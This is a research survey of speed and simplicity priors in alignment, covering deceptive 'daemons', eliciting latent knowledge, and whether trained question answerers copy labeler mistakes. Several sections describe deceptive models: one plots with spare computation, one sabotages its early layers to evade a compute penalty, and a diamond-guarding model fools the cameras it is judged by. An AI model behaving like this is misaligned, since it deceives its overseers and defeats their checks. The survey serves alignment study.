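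### Arguments over speed in 2022

A speed prior is a formal version of the preference for fast computation. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe it as a probability distribution that gives low probability to strings of symbols that no efficient computation produces. They propose a variant that can predict any sequence from a source whose probabilities are quick to estimate. Computing this variant takes doubly exponential time, so nobody could use it directly for training.

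In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger wrote that a deceptive model does everything a non-deceptive one does and must also work out why it should cooperate. He then raised three problems with this argument. First, a strong enough speed preference alone selects a lookup table that memorizes the training data, so engineers have to mix in some simplicity preference. The non-deceptive model may then be faster but have a longer description, and it's hard to know whether the trade is worthwhile. Second, a deceptive model with memory can store its conclusion about cooperating instead of working it out again each time. The third problem is the internal search in his 2019 example.

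He also doubted that fast models would generalize. In his example, balls bounce around inside a cube. If the balls mostly meet their near neighbors in training, a fast model checks only for collisions between neighbors, and it fails once the balls have mixed. A model with the shortest description checks every pair, because singling out the neighbors would take extra instructions. More varied training data would help, since the fast model would then have to learn about distant balls too.

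Experiments on network size gave Hubinger another reason for doubt. As engineers enlarge a network, its accuracy on new data often rises, falls to a low point around the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then rises again. Because of this pattern, called double descent, choosing the smallest network that fits would give an accuracy near that low point. Hubinger suggested that engineers could penalize the number of layers instead, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. He remained skeptical that a speed preference alone could solve safety problems, but he thought that moving toward one probably increases safety.

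*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, from April 2022, is more optimistic. It compares three kinds of program that pursue goals.

| Program | What it stores | Description | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-deceptive | A good stand-in for the trainers' goal | Medium | Shortest |
| Fast deceptive | The same stand-in, a goal of its own, and a test for whether training is over | Longest | Slightly longer |
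| Simple deceptive | Only a very simple goal of its own | Shortest | Longest |

The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the non-deceptive one, so neither a preference for short programs nor a preference for fast ones would select it. The simple deceptive program has a shorter description than the non-deceptive one, but on every task it must work out what the trainers want and why it should go along with them. Which of these two programs training favors depends on how heavily it penalizes running time relative to description length. Suppose the stand-in for the trainers' goal adds 1,000 bits to the non-deceptive program, and working out the goal takes the deceptive program a million operations per task. Training then favors the non-deceptive program if it penalizes each extra operation by more than a thousandth of a bit.

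The post's main reason for expecting a favorable rate is that rediscovering a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates, while a network has to store it only once. To get such a rate in practice, the post suggests giving a network few steps to think and adding more only if it can't perform well without them.

In the replies to *The Speed + Simplicity Prior*, one reader doubted that training would produce a planner with a separate slot for its goal, as the comparison assumes. The reader also described a model trained to guard diamonds, which learns that its engineers judge it through cameras and fools the cameras when it can. The reader could not think of a speed preference that would rule this out. The author agreed that the argument did not apply, because such a model isn't secretly pursuing another objective while it fools the cameras.

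*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, from July 2022, distinguishes limits on maximum computation from limits on average computation. If a network can use up to 100 units on any question, and an easy question needs only 10, a deceptive model can use the other 90 for plotting. A penalty on average computation discourages this, while a limit on the maximum doesn't. One way to apply such a penalty is to attach outputs to a network's intermediate layers and penalize answers from later layers more heavily. A model that is already deceptive might get around this by sabotaging its early layers to gain more computation time.

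In this argument, misbehavior means computation that contributes nothing to performance on the training measure. The argument therefore doesn't cover a model that predicts the labelers' answers, because predicting them lowers the loss wherever the labels are predictably wrong.

A reader replied to the July post that engineers could reject models that do badly on a separate set of test questions, but the fastest model to pass would probably be the same lookup table with just enough extra entries. The reader also suggested that networks generalize because training approximates a simplicity preference, in which case moving away from that preference would always make them generalize less well.

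*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (December 2022) states the conjecture more carefully. The conjecture is that, of all the programs that reach a given level of performance on a set of tasks that don't require deception, the fastest is not deceptive. Which program is fastest may depend on the model of computation. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. For some problems, a machine with two tapes needs a number of steps proportional to the input length N, while a machine with one tape needs about N log N.

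Finding the smallest circuit is also hard. *Getting up to speed* cites Santhanam's 2020 theorem. Assuming an unproved conjecture, the theorem links the difficulty of finding the size of a function's smallest circuit to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Private-key encryption needs such functions, so a training method that always found the smallest circuit quickly would suggest that this kind of encryption is impossible. Realistic training could at best come close, and that would help only if the fastest deceptive program were appreciably slower than the fastest non-deceptive one.

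Critics also questioned whether these arguments apply to neural networks. In a 2024 exchange, one critic told Hubinger that engineers fix a circuit's structure, size and running time before training adjusts its weights, so a preference for smaller circuits would make no difference. Hubinger answered that such analyses are easy to adapt to algorithms of fixed size. But he had once thought that a preference for small circuits might rule out deception, and he now thought it would not.

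### A fast extractor for a model's knowledge

In June 2021 Christiano had applied the intuition about small circuits to question answering. Start with a model that already predicts well, such as the one in the vault that forecasts what the camera will show, and leave it as it is. Then train a separate extractor that sees only the question and the predictor's activations, the numbers that the predictor computes on the way to its forecast:

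answer = E(Z(x), q)

Here x is the video, q is the question, Z(x) is the full set of activations and E is the extractor. Engineers train E on questions that people can judge, either by matching people's answers or by asking people whether one answer is much better than another. They also penalize E heavily for computation, in the extreme case by choosing the smallest circuit that gives good answers. They hope E will also answer correctly where people can't judge.

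E has to put the predictor's concepts into people's terms, so it needs some information about how people talk. Reusing the predictor's model of people would keep E's description short, but E would have to run that model for every question. Christiano expected that hard-coding the relevant facts about how people answer would be faster. He also thought E could find the rest of what it needs, because a predictor that reasons in some internal language must have a fast way of reading its own statements.

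He called the approach "kind of silly". One of his objections was that the predictor's parts develop together, while the extractor has to make sense of activations that nobody designed for it to read. He expected that in practice engineers would have to train the extractor alongside the predictor, because otherwise the predictor's internal language might become too strange to learn.

Christiano's most basic objection was that the extractor would have to duplicate knowledge about people that the predictor already had. Training generally rewards models for storing such knowledge only once, and he thought a scheme that worked against this pressure would be unstable.

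### When the predictor already has the labeler's answer

The failure that worried Christiano most can occur without the extractor simulating anyone, because the predictor might already have done so. Suppose a guard watches the same camera as the owner and writes "diamond present" in a logbook. The predictor may compute that entry to predict what the guard does next, and the extractor can read it. This is faster than finding the diamond in the world model, and it matches the labels in training. If a thief hacks the camera, the logbook will be wrong in the same way as the labeler.

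Christiano listed other ways this could happen. Someone in the predicted scene might be thinking about how labelers answer. An adversary might work out answers that would do well in training, hoping that the extractor will copy them. Even if nobody computes complete answers, the predictor might contain fragments that save the extractor work. He thought none of these cases was especially likely, but that it was a bad idea to rely on the predictor never computing anything inconvenient.

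One possible solution relies on the predictor running before anyone asks a question, so it would need answers to every possible question in advance. Christiano feared that it could do this by translating much of what it represents into ordinary sentences, which the extractor would then only need to search. He also considered using a model as large as the predictor to help test answers for consistency. This test would get harder as the predictor grew, so answers that the predictor happened to contain might not pass it.

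His most developed idea was to penalize the extractor for all the computation behind its answer, including the predictor's. If someone in the scene notices a cat and writes "There is a cat in the room", the predictor has to represent the cat before it can predict the note. Reading the note would therefore take more computation than reading the predictor's representation of the cat, provided that translating that representation into words takes little computation. But penalizing the predictor's computation also favors extractors that redo the predictor's work in a faster way, and the result might not reflect what the predictor represents.

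To close that loophole, Christiano proposed learning a translation between the predictor's concepts and a person's, together with evidence that the translated concepts behave as the person expects. If people know that dogs bark at cats, for example, the system might simulate scenes with dogs and cats and check that the dogs bark. Training would minimize the computation needed to produce the evidence. The person's concept of what the camera shows would have to correspond to the predictor's actual output. A faster substitute for the predictor would then save no computation, because the system would have to run both to show that they agree. Reading the guard's logbook would also take a lot of computation, since the evidence would have to include a simulation of the guard.

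He described a version in which both the person's and the predictor's models of the world are networks of variables, each depending on a few others. This version required the translation to reproduce the person's probabilities exactly, which is unrealistic because people's models of the world are inaccurate. The separate pieces of evidence would also overlap, and the system would do the same computation several times. By the end he was more optimistic than when he started, though he still thought success was less likely than not.

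In the same discussion, another researcher asked whether the plan was to make the extractor fast and accurate but not complex enough to be deceptive. Christiano answered that he was mostly worried instead about an extractor that shares parts with the predictor's model of people and so generalizes as a person would rather than correctly. He wrote that one could call this deception, but he thought it was "a somewhat simpler phenomenon". A daemon has goals of its own and must decide when to cooperate, and the 2018 argument is that removing this decision saves operations. An extractor that repeats what a labeler would say makes no such decision, so its circuit can't be made smaller in this way.

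## When a preference for small circuits can outweigh a better fit

The minimal-circuit conjecture is about the smallest circuit that solves a given problem. Engineers who train a question answerer can check only whether its answers match the labels, so the problem it is trained to solve is matching them. If labelers always answer "three" when a chair is behind the pillar, every circuit that solves this problem, including the smallest, also answers "three". The smallest circuit may contain no agent with goals of its own, as the conjecture predicts, and still miscount the chairs.

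The conjecture could therefore be true without giving the owner honest answers. A preference for small circuits helps her only if training selects a smaller circuit despite a somewhat worse fit, which depends on how training combines fit and size. It might use size only to choose among the models that fit best, pick the smallest model that fits well enough, or add a penalty on size to the loss.

### Size as a tie-breaker

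Suppose we have the ten thousand chair questions again, but without random slips in the labels. The label is correct for 9,900 of them, and in the other 100 a chair is hidden and the label is "three". The labeler-predictor matches all 10,000 labels and the honest answerer matches 9,900. If size only breaks ties between models that fit equally well, training would reject the honest answerer even if it were a thousand times smaller, and even if only one question had a hidden chair.

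A tie-breaker can favor honesty only when the labels contain no systematic mistakes, and much of the work on this problem assumes exactly that. Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* compares an honest answerer, M+, with a labeler-predictor, M−, when both use the same world model and the same procedure for drawing conclusions from it. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after training on data D are

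p(M+ | D) / p(M− | D) = [p(M+) / p(M−)] × [p(D | M+) / p(D | M−)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior, or starting odds, and the second compares how well the models fit the labels. Hubinger considered only models with zero loss, which give every label a probability of 1, so the second ratio is 1 and the prior alone determines the result. He called this assumption "somewhat questionable" for training that stops before the loss has finished falling, though he didn't expect it to hide major problems. He also noted that building a dataset on which both models have zero loss takes real work. A single predictable mistake breaks the zero-loss assumption, because M+ gives the wrong label a probability of 0. The second ratio is then 0, and no prior can make up for it.

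Even with perfect labels, Hubinger doubted that a preference for short models would be enough. M− can treat the question as a string of characters and find what a person would reply to it, while M+ has to interpret its meaning, which takes a long description. The world model already describes people who understand the language, so M+ might reuse that description and save the extra length. He thought this plausible but gave two cases in which it fails. The world model might represent people as networks of neurons, which would make the meanings of words hard to extract. Or it might represent how people use language with their biases included. The simplest way to reuse that knowledge would then copy the mistakes too, and M+ would give the same answers as M−.

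Christiano and colleagues also ignored labeling mistakes when they looked for a penalty that would favor the honest answerer. Training minimizes the loss plus the penalty, and since both answerers have the same loss, it favors the one with the lower penalty. They proposed several penalties and tried to construct a case where each one would fail.

A labeler-predictor has to contain a model of how a person thinks, while an honest answerer needs a translation for each human concept, so a penalty on length favors the honest answerer only while the translation is shorter than the model. The model of the person has a fixed length, but the translation gets longer as the AI's picture of the world moves further from the person's. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the AI represents the room as molecules, then as atoms, then as fields, each step adds to the translation, until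 it is longer than the model of the person.

A penalty on computation has a similar problem. Imitating a person means reasoning through everything she would infer from the video, even for one question, while an honest answerer can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, a lookup may have to consult a great many of them, while the work of imitating the person stays the same unless the training questions require very hard inferences. Christiano and colleagues thought this penalty was much more promising than the one on length, because a cleverly chosen dataset might force those inferences.

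Another proposal is to penalize an answerer for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen that later rips. An honest answerer can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but an answerer that predicts the labeler's answer has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the camera will show the rip. The penalty fails if the robber first hacks the camera perfectly and takes the diamond later, and only if nobody will notice. Once he has hacked the camera, the predictor can work out that the owner will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether he will steal it. An answerer that stops at whichever conclusion comes first will report that the diamond is safe.

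To succeed, a penalty on circuit size would have to decide between models that fit the labels equally well. When the labels contain predictable mistakes, the penalty would also have to be large enough to outweigh the better fit of a model that copies those mistakes.

### The smallest circuit that fits well enough

One example in Christiano's *Open question* is the smallest circuit that predicts his behavior "at some level of accuracy". A circuit can reach that level without matching every label, so the honest answerer may qualify.

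Statisticians have studied the models that pass such a test. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define a near-optimal set, which they call the Rashomon set, as

near-optimal set = all models f with L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

L is the share of training labels that a model fails to match, "best" is the model with the smallest L, and θ is a margin that the engineers choose. If they accept any model within one percentage point of the best accuracy, θ is 0.01. In the chair data, the labeler-predictor has an L of 0 and the honest answerer has an L of 0.01, so the honest answerer meets an accuracy floor of 99 percent but not one of 99.5 percent. Setting the floor relative to the best model also allows for random slips in the labels. If slips spoil another 1 percent of the labels, no model that generalizes can match more than 99 percent of them. The honest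 answerer would then fall below a fixed floor of 99 percent, even though it is still within a point of the best model.

Even if the honest answerer passes the floor, training may not pick it, because the rule picks the smallest circuit that passes. A 99 percent floor lets a circuit miss any 100 of 10,000 labels. The honest answerer misses 100 labels on hidden chairs, where it is right and the labels are wrong, but another circuit could miss correct labels instead. Suppose the honest answerer has 9,000 fewer operations than the labeler-predictor. Suppose also that 40 questions require telling stools from chairs, which takes 6,000 operations, and 50 others show a dimly lit room, which takes 5,000 operations to handle. A labeler-predictor without those two abilities would miss at most 90 labels, so it would pass, and it would have 2,000 fewer operations than the honest answerer.

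| Circuit | Operations saved | Labels missed | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler-predictor | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Labeler-predictor that confuses stools with chairs | 6,000 | 40 | 9,860 |
| Honest answerer | 9,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Labeler-predictor that confuses stools with chairs and fails in dim light | 11,000 | 90 | 9,810 |

A floor of 99 percent selects the last circuit, which gives fewer true answers than any of the others. A floor of 99.5 percent selects the circuit that only confuses stools with chairs. The honest answerer is selected only if reporting the truth about hidden chairs saves more operations than any other way of missing up to 100 labels, and a preference for small circuits does not guarantee that.

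Random slips let more models into the near-optimal set. If each label flips with probability ρ, a model that would have missed a share L of the original labels now misses, on average,

L with slips = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) L

The term ρ is the same for every model, but the factor (1 − 2ρ) shrinks the differences between them. When 20 percent of labels contain slips, the honest answerer trails the labeler-predictor by 0.6 percentage points instead of 1. Slips on this scale are common. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that 8 to 38.5 percent of labels in real datasets are wrong.

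Slips also lead analysts to simpler models for a separate reason. Semenova and colleagues proved that random label flips make a model's loss vary more, which widens the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the gap and switch to a simpler kind of model. When Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree, meaning the number of successive questions it uses to classify a case, fell as the noise increased. Across 19 datasets, they also found that simpler classes of model have a larger share of members that perform nearly as well as the best one.

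*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that accuracy and simplicity don't conflict when there is enough noise and simple models can approximate complicated ones well enough. Systematic mistakes follow a definite rule, so they don't act like noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) contrasts noisy data with labels that a complicated function generates without any noise. Labelers who always miss hidden chairs produce labels of the second kind, and a simpler model that leaves out their mistake fits worse on every hidden chair. Noise can let simpler models compete on accuracy, including the honest answerer if it is simpler, but it doesn't favor the honest answerer over other simple models that make real errors.

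### A penalty added to the loss

The most common arrangement adds the size penalty to the loss, so that a better fit and a smaller model can trade against each other directly. The trade is easiest to calculate when size means description length, because both quantities are then in bits. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the questions. The sender first transmits a model and then whatever corrections the receiver needs to recover the labels exactly. The total cost is

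cost(M) = K(M) + n × (average loss of M, in bits)

where K(M) is the model's length in bits and n is the number of questions. A loss in bits uses logarithms to base 2 in place of natural logarithms. Minimizing this cost is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule with a prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit of length.

Suppose the honest answerer is 9,000 bits shorter than the labeler-predictor. This assumption is generous to honesty, since Christiano's own rough estimates make the labeler-predictor the shorter of the two, in which case length and fit both favor it. Suppose also that there are two possible answers to each question, that 1 percent of the labels are systematic mistakes, and that there are no slips. The labeler-predictor predicts every label with near certainty and has almost no loss. The honest answerer does best by putting 99 percent on the truth, and its average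 loss is

0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits

The labeler-predictor's total cost falls below the honest answerer's when 0.081n exceeds 9,000, which happens after about 111,000 questions. If only 0.1 percent of the labels are mistakes, the honest answerer can put 99.9 percent probability on the true answer, and its loss is about 0.0114 bits per question. The crossover then comes after about 789,000 questions. That is only about seven times as many questions, though mistakes are ten times rarer, because the honest answerer is more confident and each mistake adds more to its loss. The crossover therefore takes fewer mistakes, about 790 instead of 1,110.

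The same calculation gives what Christiano and colleagues call the margin of error, the rate of mistakes that a bias towards the honest answerer can withstand. A head start of 9,000 bits withstands about 1,140 mistakes in 100,000 questions, 760 in a million, and 400 in a billion. Christiano and colleagues imagine needing a billion labels without a single error, but on these assumptions about one mistake in 2.5 million labels would be tolerable. They also point out that the margin grows if the honest answerer can learn from less data, which agrees with these figures.

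Random slips delay the crossover because they make every model's predictions less certain. If 20 percent of the labels flip at random in addition to the 1 percent of systematic mistakes, the labeler-predictor's average loss rises to 0.722 bits and the honest answerer's to 0.734. The difference shrinks to about 0.012 bits, so the crossover moves from 111,000 questions to about 760,000. The crossover still happens because the difference stays above zero.

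A speed penalty works differently because a model repeats its computation on every question but needs to be described only once. Suppose the labeler-predictor needs a billion more operations per question than the honest answerer. Training then favors the honest answerer if the penalty is more than 0.081 bits per billion operations, whether there are a thousand questions or a trillion. The number of questions also doesn't matter for a size penalty with a constant weight in the average loss.

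A fixed penalty on computation that is large enough to favor honesty also discourages any other computation that lowers the loss by less than its penalty. Suppose telling stools from chairs takes a billion operations and matters on 0.4 percent of questions. A model that can't do it loses at most 0.038 bits per question. If the penalty for those operations were 0.081 bits per question, training would drop the ability, and no amount of further data would bring it back. The resulting model could be honest about hidden chairs but wrong about stools. The engineers would need a penalty large enough to remove the labeler's mistakes and small enough to keep every ability they need, and they can't tell from the labels alone whether one exists.

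Experiments provide evidence that networks trade fit against complexity in roughly this way. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from a fixed collection of tasks. In one setting, each task was an urn with its own mix of balls, and the network had to predict the next ball from those already drawn. A memorizing predictor stores the training urns and infers which one the balls came from. A generalizing predictor allows for any mix and estimates it from the balls drawn so far. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training urns but is more complex because it stores them all.

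With a moderate number of urns, the networks first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues explained the change with a formula for the odds:

log odds of memorizing = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (complexity difference)

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and γ and α are constants. A third constant, β, sets the weight given to complexity. After the researchers fitted only these three constants to the outputs of some of the networks, the formula predicted the networks' outputs in the urn setting with an average rank correlation of 0.97. They estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data with standard software.

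If the formula applied to labels with predictable mistakes, the labeler-predictor would replace the memorizing predictor as the longer, better-fitting model. Evidence in the formula grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the crossover would come later than in the simple calculation. For example, if evidence grew as the square root of the number of questions and γ were 1, the 111,000 questions would become about 12 billion, and cutting the rate of mistakes from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would delay the crossover fiftyfold instead of sevenfold. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the time to the crossover can approach infinity when two predictors give nearly the same outputs. Training might therefore never reach the crossover in practice if mistakes are very rare.

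However, wider networks in their experiments switched to memorizing more readily, and the fitted complexity penalty shrank exponentially with width. A bias towards simple models that keeps a small network answering honestly could therefore be too weak in a larger one. The experiments had only two serious candidate solutions and no wrong labels, and the researchers describe the link they draw between compressed length and what is complex for a transformer as a crucial limitation. The results support the general form of the trade-off more than any particular crossover point.

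### When the smallest predictor leaves out the mistakes

The best case for small circuits comes from the discussion under Christiano's 2018 post. One reader imagined data from a noisy version of a powerful agent, where a function f describes the agent's behavior without the noise. Christiano supposed that the noise replaces 5 percent of the outputs with random ones, and that a circuit must guess the output with a high enough probability. The smallest circuit that succeeds will compute f without storing the noise, so it will pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the noisy agent does.

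The reader meant this as a difficulty for one definition of a daemon, but it also suggests a reply to the argument about labels. If a labeler is a truthful person with some noise added, the smallest good predictor of her answers should leave out the noise. This is correct for random slips, which even the best-fitting model leaves out. But f describes the labeler at her most attentive, and even then she counts three chairs, so removing the noise does not correct that mistake.

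Another reader pointed out that if the noise consists of occasional weak actions that look strong to weaker agents, a circuit can get the same behavior by running a weaker agent, probably with less computation. The labeler who doesn't connect the earlier footage with the pillar resembles such an agent. Her mistake comes from reasoning less, so a circuit that reproduces it may need no extra computation, and a preference for small circuits might even favor the mistake.

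The reply does carry over to predictable mistakes if most labelers avoid them on every question and engineers look only at the model's top answer. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied yes-or-no labels that flip with a probability f(x) that depends on the question. If η(x) is the true chance that the answer is yes, the chance that the label is "yes" is

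η̄(x) = (1 − f(x)) η(x) + f(x) (1 − η(x))

Rearranging gives

η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) (η(x) − ½)

When the labelers' error rate f(x) is below one half, the best guess about the label is also the best guess about the truth. At one half, the labels contain no information about the truth, and above it, the best guess about the label is wrong. For example, f(x) is 1 if every labeler misses the hidden chair.

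The guarantee also weakens as mistakes become more common. Menon and colleagues proved that a classifier's excess error on the truth is at most its excess error on the labels multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ is the labelers' error rate on the question they most often get wrong. That factor is 2.5 when ρ is 30 percent and 50 when it is 49 percent. The result also assumes that training can choose any function, and Menon and colleagues warn that it may fail within a restricted class, such as circuits under a size limit.

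The agreement between labels and truth holds only at a threshold of one half, and the vault's owner needs a different one. She might want an alarm whenever the chance of theft exceeds 10 percent. If labelers misjudge a certain kind of scene 30 percent of the time, a 10 percent chance of theft means a 34 percent chance that the label is "stolen". If they never misjudge that kind of scene, the chance of that label is 10 percent. To set the alarm correctly, she needs to know how often labelers are wrong on each kind of scene, and the labels don't provide that.

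A chess model can play better than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (2024) describes networks with 50 million parameters trained to predict people's moves in online games, using only games below a chosen player rating. The researchers proved that such a model can't surpass the players it learned from if it chooses moves in the proportions it has learned. It can if it learns from several players and concentrates on the moves it predicts are most likely, a method called low-temperature sampling. This helps when weak players make different mistakes, because the good move can still be the most common one. It doesn't help with a blunder that most of them would make, because that blunder remains the most likely move.

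When most labelers share a mistake, only the preference for small circuits could keep the question answerer from copying it. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that when the error rate varies with the question, no method can learn reliably from noisy labels without clean examples or strong assumptions. Without either, even the best method has an unavoidable error proportional to the average rate of wrong labels. Preferring small circuits amounts to one such assumption, that the truth is easier to compute than the labels.

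That assumption may hold for some mistakes and not for others. In the description-length calculation, each unpredicted mistake adds about 8 bits to the honest answerer's total when 1 percent of labels are wrong. A pattern that accounts for 100 mistakes is therefore worth learning if it takes fewer than about 800 bits to describe. A quirk that affects a single label isn't worth describing, so a short model leaves it out, as it does a slip. As the data grow and the quirk recurs, describing it will eventually save more bits than the description takes. The crossover comes at 111,000 questions if predicting the hidden-chair mistakes takes 9,000 extra bits. If a short rule about pillars is enough to predict them, the honest answerer could have the longer total after only a few thousand questions.

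## Whether copying mistakes means simulating the labeler

A model can reproduce the hidden-chair mistake with a short rule about pillars, without representing the labeler. The loss determines which answers fit best on the training questions, but not how a model computes them. The method matters to the vault's owner because two models that give the same answer to every training question can differ when a thief tries something new.

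### Three ways to give the same wrong answer

Suppose the vault's training clips include several thefts in which someone hung a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. Each time, the labelers said the diamond was still there. At least three kinds of question answerer fit these labels perfectly.

A full labeler-predictor simulates the labeler's reasoning about the video. An honest answerer with exceptions reports where the diamond is unless a stored rule applies, such as "if a photograph of the diamond is in front of the lens, answer yes". A hard-coded circuit stores facts about how people answer, such as "people say yes when the picture shows a diamond on the pedestal", and applies them to the predicted video without simulating anyone's reasoning or looking up the diamond's location.

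Consider two thefts unlike any in training. In one, the thief splices a device into the camera's cable and sends a flawless artificial picture of the vault, which would fool the labeler. In the other, he plays a ten-second recording in a loop, so the clock on the vault's wall appears to jump back every ten seconds. The labeler would notice this and conclude that the diamond was gone.

| Theft | Labeler | Labeler-predictor | Honest answerer with exceptions | Hard-coded circuit |
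|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph in front of the lens (in training) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flawless false picture (new) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Looped recording with a jumping clock (new) | No | No | No | Yes |

The true answer is "no" in every row. The honest answerer with exceptions repeats the mistakes in its training labels but still reports both new thefts. It fits the labels as well as the labeler-predictor does, so a model with the best fit can copy every predictable mistake in training without getting every new trick wrong. The hard-coded circuit does worse than the labeler because none of its rules covers clocks.

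These differences depend on how broadly each stored rule applies. "Answer yes if there is a photograph in front of the lens" and "answer yes if the picture is false" fit the training clips equally well, but the model would report the new thefts honestly only if it had stored the narrower rule. If the training set contained dozens of different tricks, a rule such as "answer according to what the camera shows" would be shorter than dozens of separate exceptions. An honest answerer with that one exception would behave much like a labeler-predictor.

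### An answerer that reasons for itself

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the common description of the labeler-predictor, as a model that wants to look good to its labelers, misplaces the difficulty. It considers a model trained directly on questions and correct human answers, without access to a predictor. Even if the easiest way to answer were to reason as people do, working out the answer would be a simpler objective than predicting what people think, which adds a step. But the model would still fail on questions much harder than people can answer, because its training would not have taught it how to answer them.

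On this view, the labeler-predictor belongs to a larger class of answerers that reason from the predictor's inputs instead of using the predictor's conclusions. Some might use concepts that no person uses. Answerers in this class fail on hard questions because they lack the ability, whatever their objective, so the aim should be an answerer structured to translate the predictor's conclusions into words.

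A circuit can copy a mistake without representing the person who made it. A circuit that counts the chairs visible in the current picture answers "three" because, like the labeler, it uses only that picture. Other mistakes come from habit. If labelers tend to agree with leading questions, a circuit that only reasons from limited information won't reproduce that tendency. To do so, a circuit needs information about people, either as a stored rule or as a simulation. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* accepts a version of this point, that the more human biases show in the data, the more likely a model is to learn to predict what people think.

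A reader commenting on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* argued that predicting which of many correct wordings a person will choose takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. A few stored rules may be enough to predict yes-or-no answers about the diamond, but probably not whole paragraphs.

### What each mechanism adds to the description

In a 2021 illustration, Christiano supposed that a world model takes a trillion bits to describe, that the labeler-predictor adds 1,000 bits, and that the honest answerer adds 10,000. The labeler-predictor adds fewer because it only has to point to the answer that the labelers in the world model give, while the honest answerer has to store the meanings of words.

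With these numbers, a preference for short descriptions selects the labeler-predictor even if every label is correct. Adding exceptions makes the honest answerer longer still, so it can be selected only if translating takes fewer bits than predicting the labeler. Suppose, as in the earlier crossover calculation, that the honest answerer is 9,000 bits shorter and that each kind of mistake takes 200 bits to describe. The honest answerer can then store exceptions for up to 45 kinds of mistake before the labeler-predictor becomes shorter. Storing exceptions is therefore the shorter way to copy labelers who make only a few kinds of mistake, but simulating the labeler is shorter when there are many kinds, because one simulation covers them all.

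Christiano's numbers depend on the answerer reusing people already in the world model. Christiano and colleagues chose not to focus on that case. They argue that even if engineers prevented this, the answerer could contain its own model of a person, which might still be shorter than an honest translation.

They give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules about their neighbors. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one with five living cells that moves diagonally. An honest answerer has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object. A labeler-predictor stores how each kind behaves, along with the people's method of inferring objects from counts. As the objects get larger, the stored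 patterns grow in proportion, while the descriptions of behavior grow more slowly. Past some size, the honest answerer has the longer description, even though the predictor contains no model of people for the labeler-predictor to reuse.

### Making the honest answerer pay for itself

Christiano proposed a way to cancel the labeler-predictor's 9,000-bit advantage, and Hubinger examined the proposal's problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The model has one world model and two output heads, one that answers honestly and one that predicts the labeler's answers. Training fills in the model in two stages, where N is the size of the world model, a trillion bits.

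1. Specify both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the other half, including the people, but accept only versions in which the two heads agree on a small set of carefully labeled questions.

The second stage would normally take N/2 bits. But if the honest head is already in place, most ways of filling in the people make them use language wrongly, so the heads disagree. Suppose only one version in 2^10,000 passes. Picking one version out of a set 2^10,000 times smaller takes 10,000 fewer bits, and the total is

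(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This equals the length of the labeler-predictor alone. In effect, the facts about language that the honest head needs also help describe the labelers, so the model doesn't have to store them twice.

For a neural network, Christiano replaced bits with distances between settings of the weights. Let θ₀ be the initial weights, θ₁ the weights after the first stage and θ₂ the final ones. Let L(θ₂) be the log probability that the final network gives to the labels, C(θ) the average disagreement between the heads, and λ a large constant. Training looks for the weights that maximize

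L(θ₂) − |θ₁ − θ₀|² − |θ₂ − θ₁|² − λC(θ₂) − ln ∫ exp(−|θ − θ₁|² − λC(θ)) dθ

The squared distances stand in for description length, and λC(θ₂) penalizes disagreement. When few networks near θ₁ have heads that agree, the integral is small, so subtracting its logarithm raises the score. This corresponds to the 10,000 bits saved.

The scheme can at best produce a tie. It can't save more bits than it takes to specify the honest head, because training could always make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other. To break the tie, Christiano suggested labeling with two processes: a simple one that asks a person in the scene, and a careful one that also uses other footage, several people's answers and help from AI systems. The heads must agree on a small set of questions that the simple process gets right, and the main head must also fit a larger set that includes questions on which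 the careful process corrected the simple one. If predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits, the candidates compare as follows.

| Main head | Second head | Bits beyond the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts the simple process | 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts the careful process | 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 |
| Predicts the careful process | Predicts the simple process | Over 1,000, if agreement saves little |
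| Predicts the careful process | Predicts the careful process | 2,000 |
| Predicts the careful process | Honest | 2,000 |

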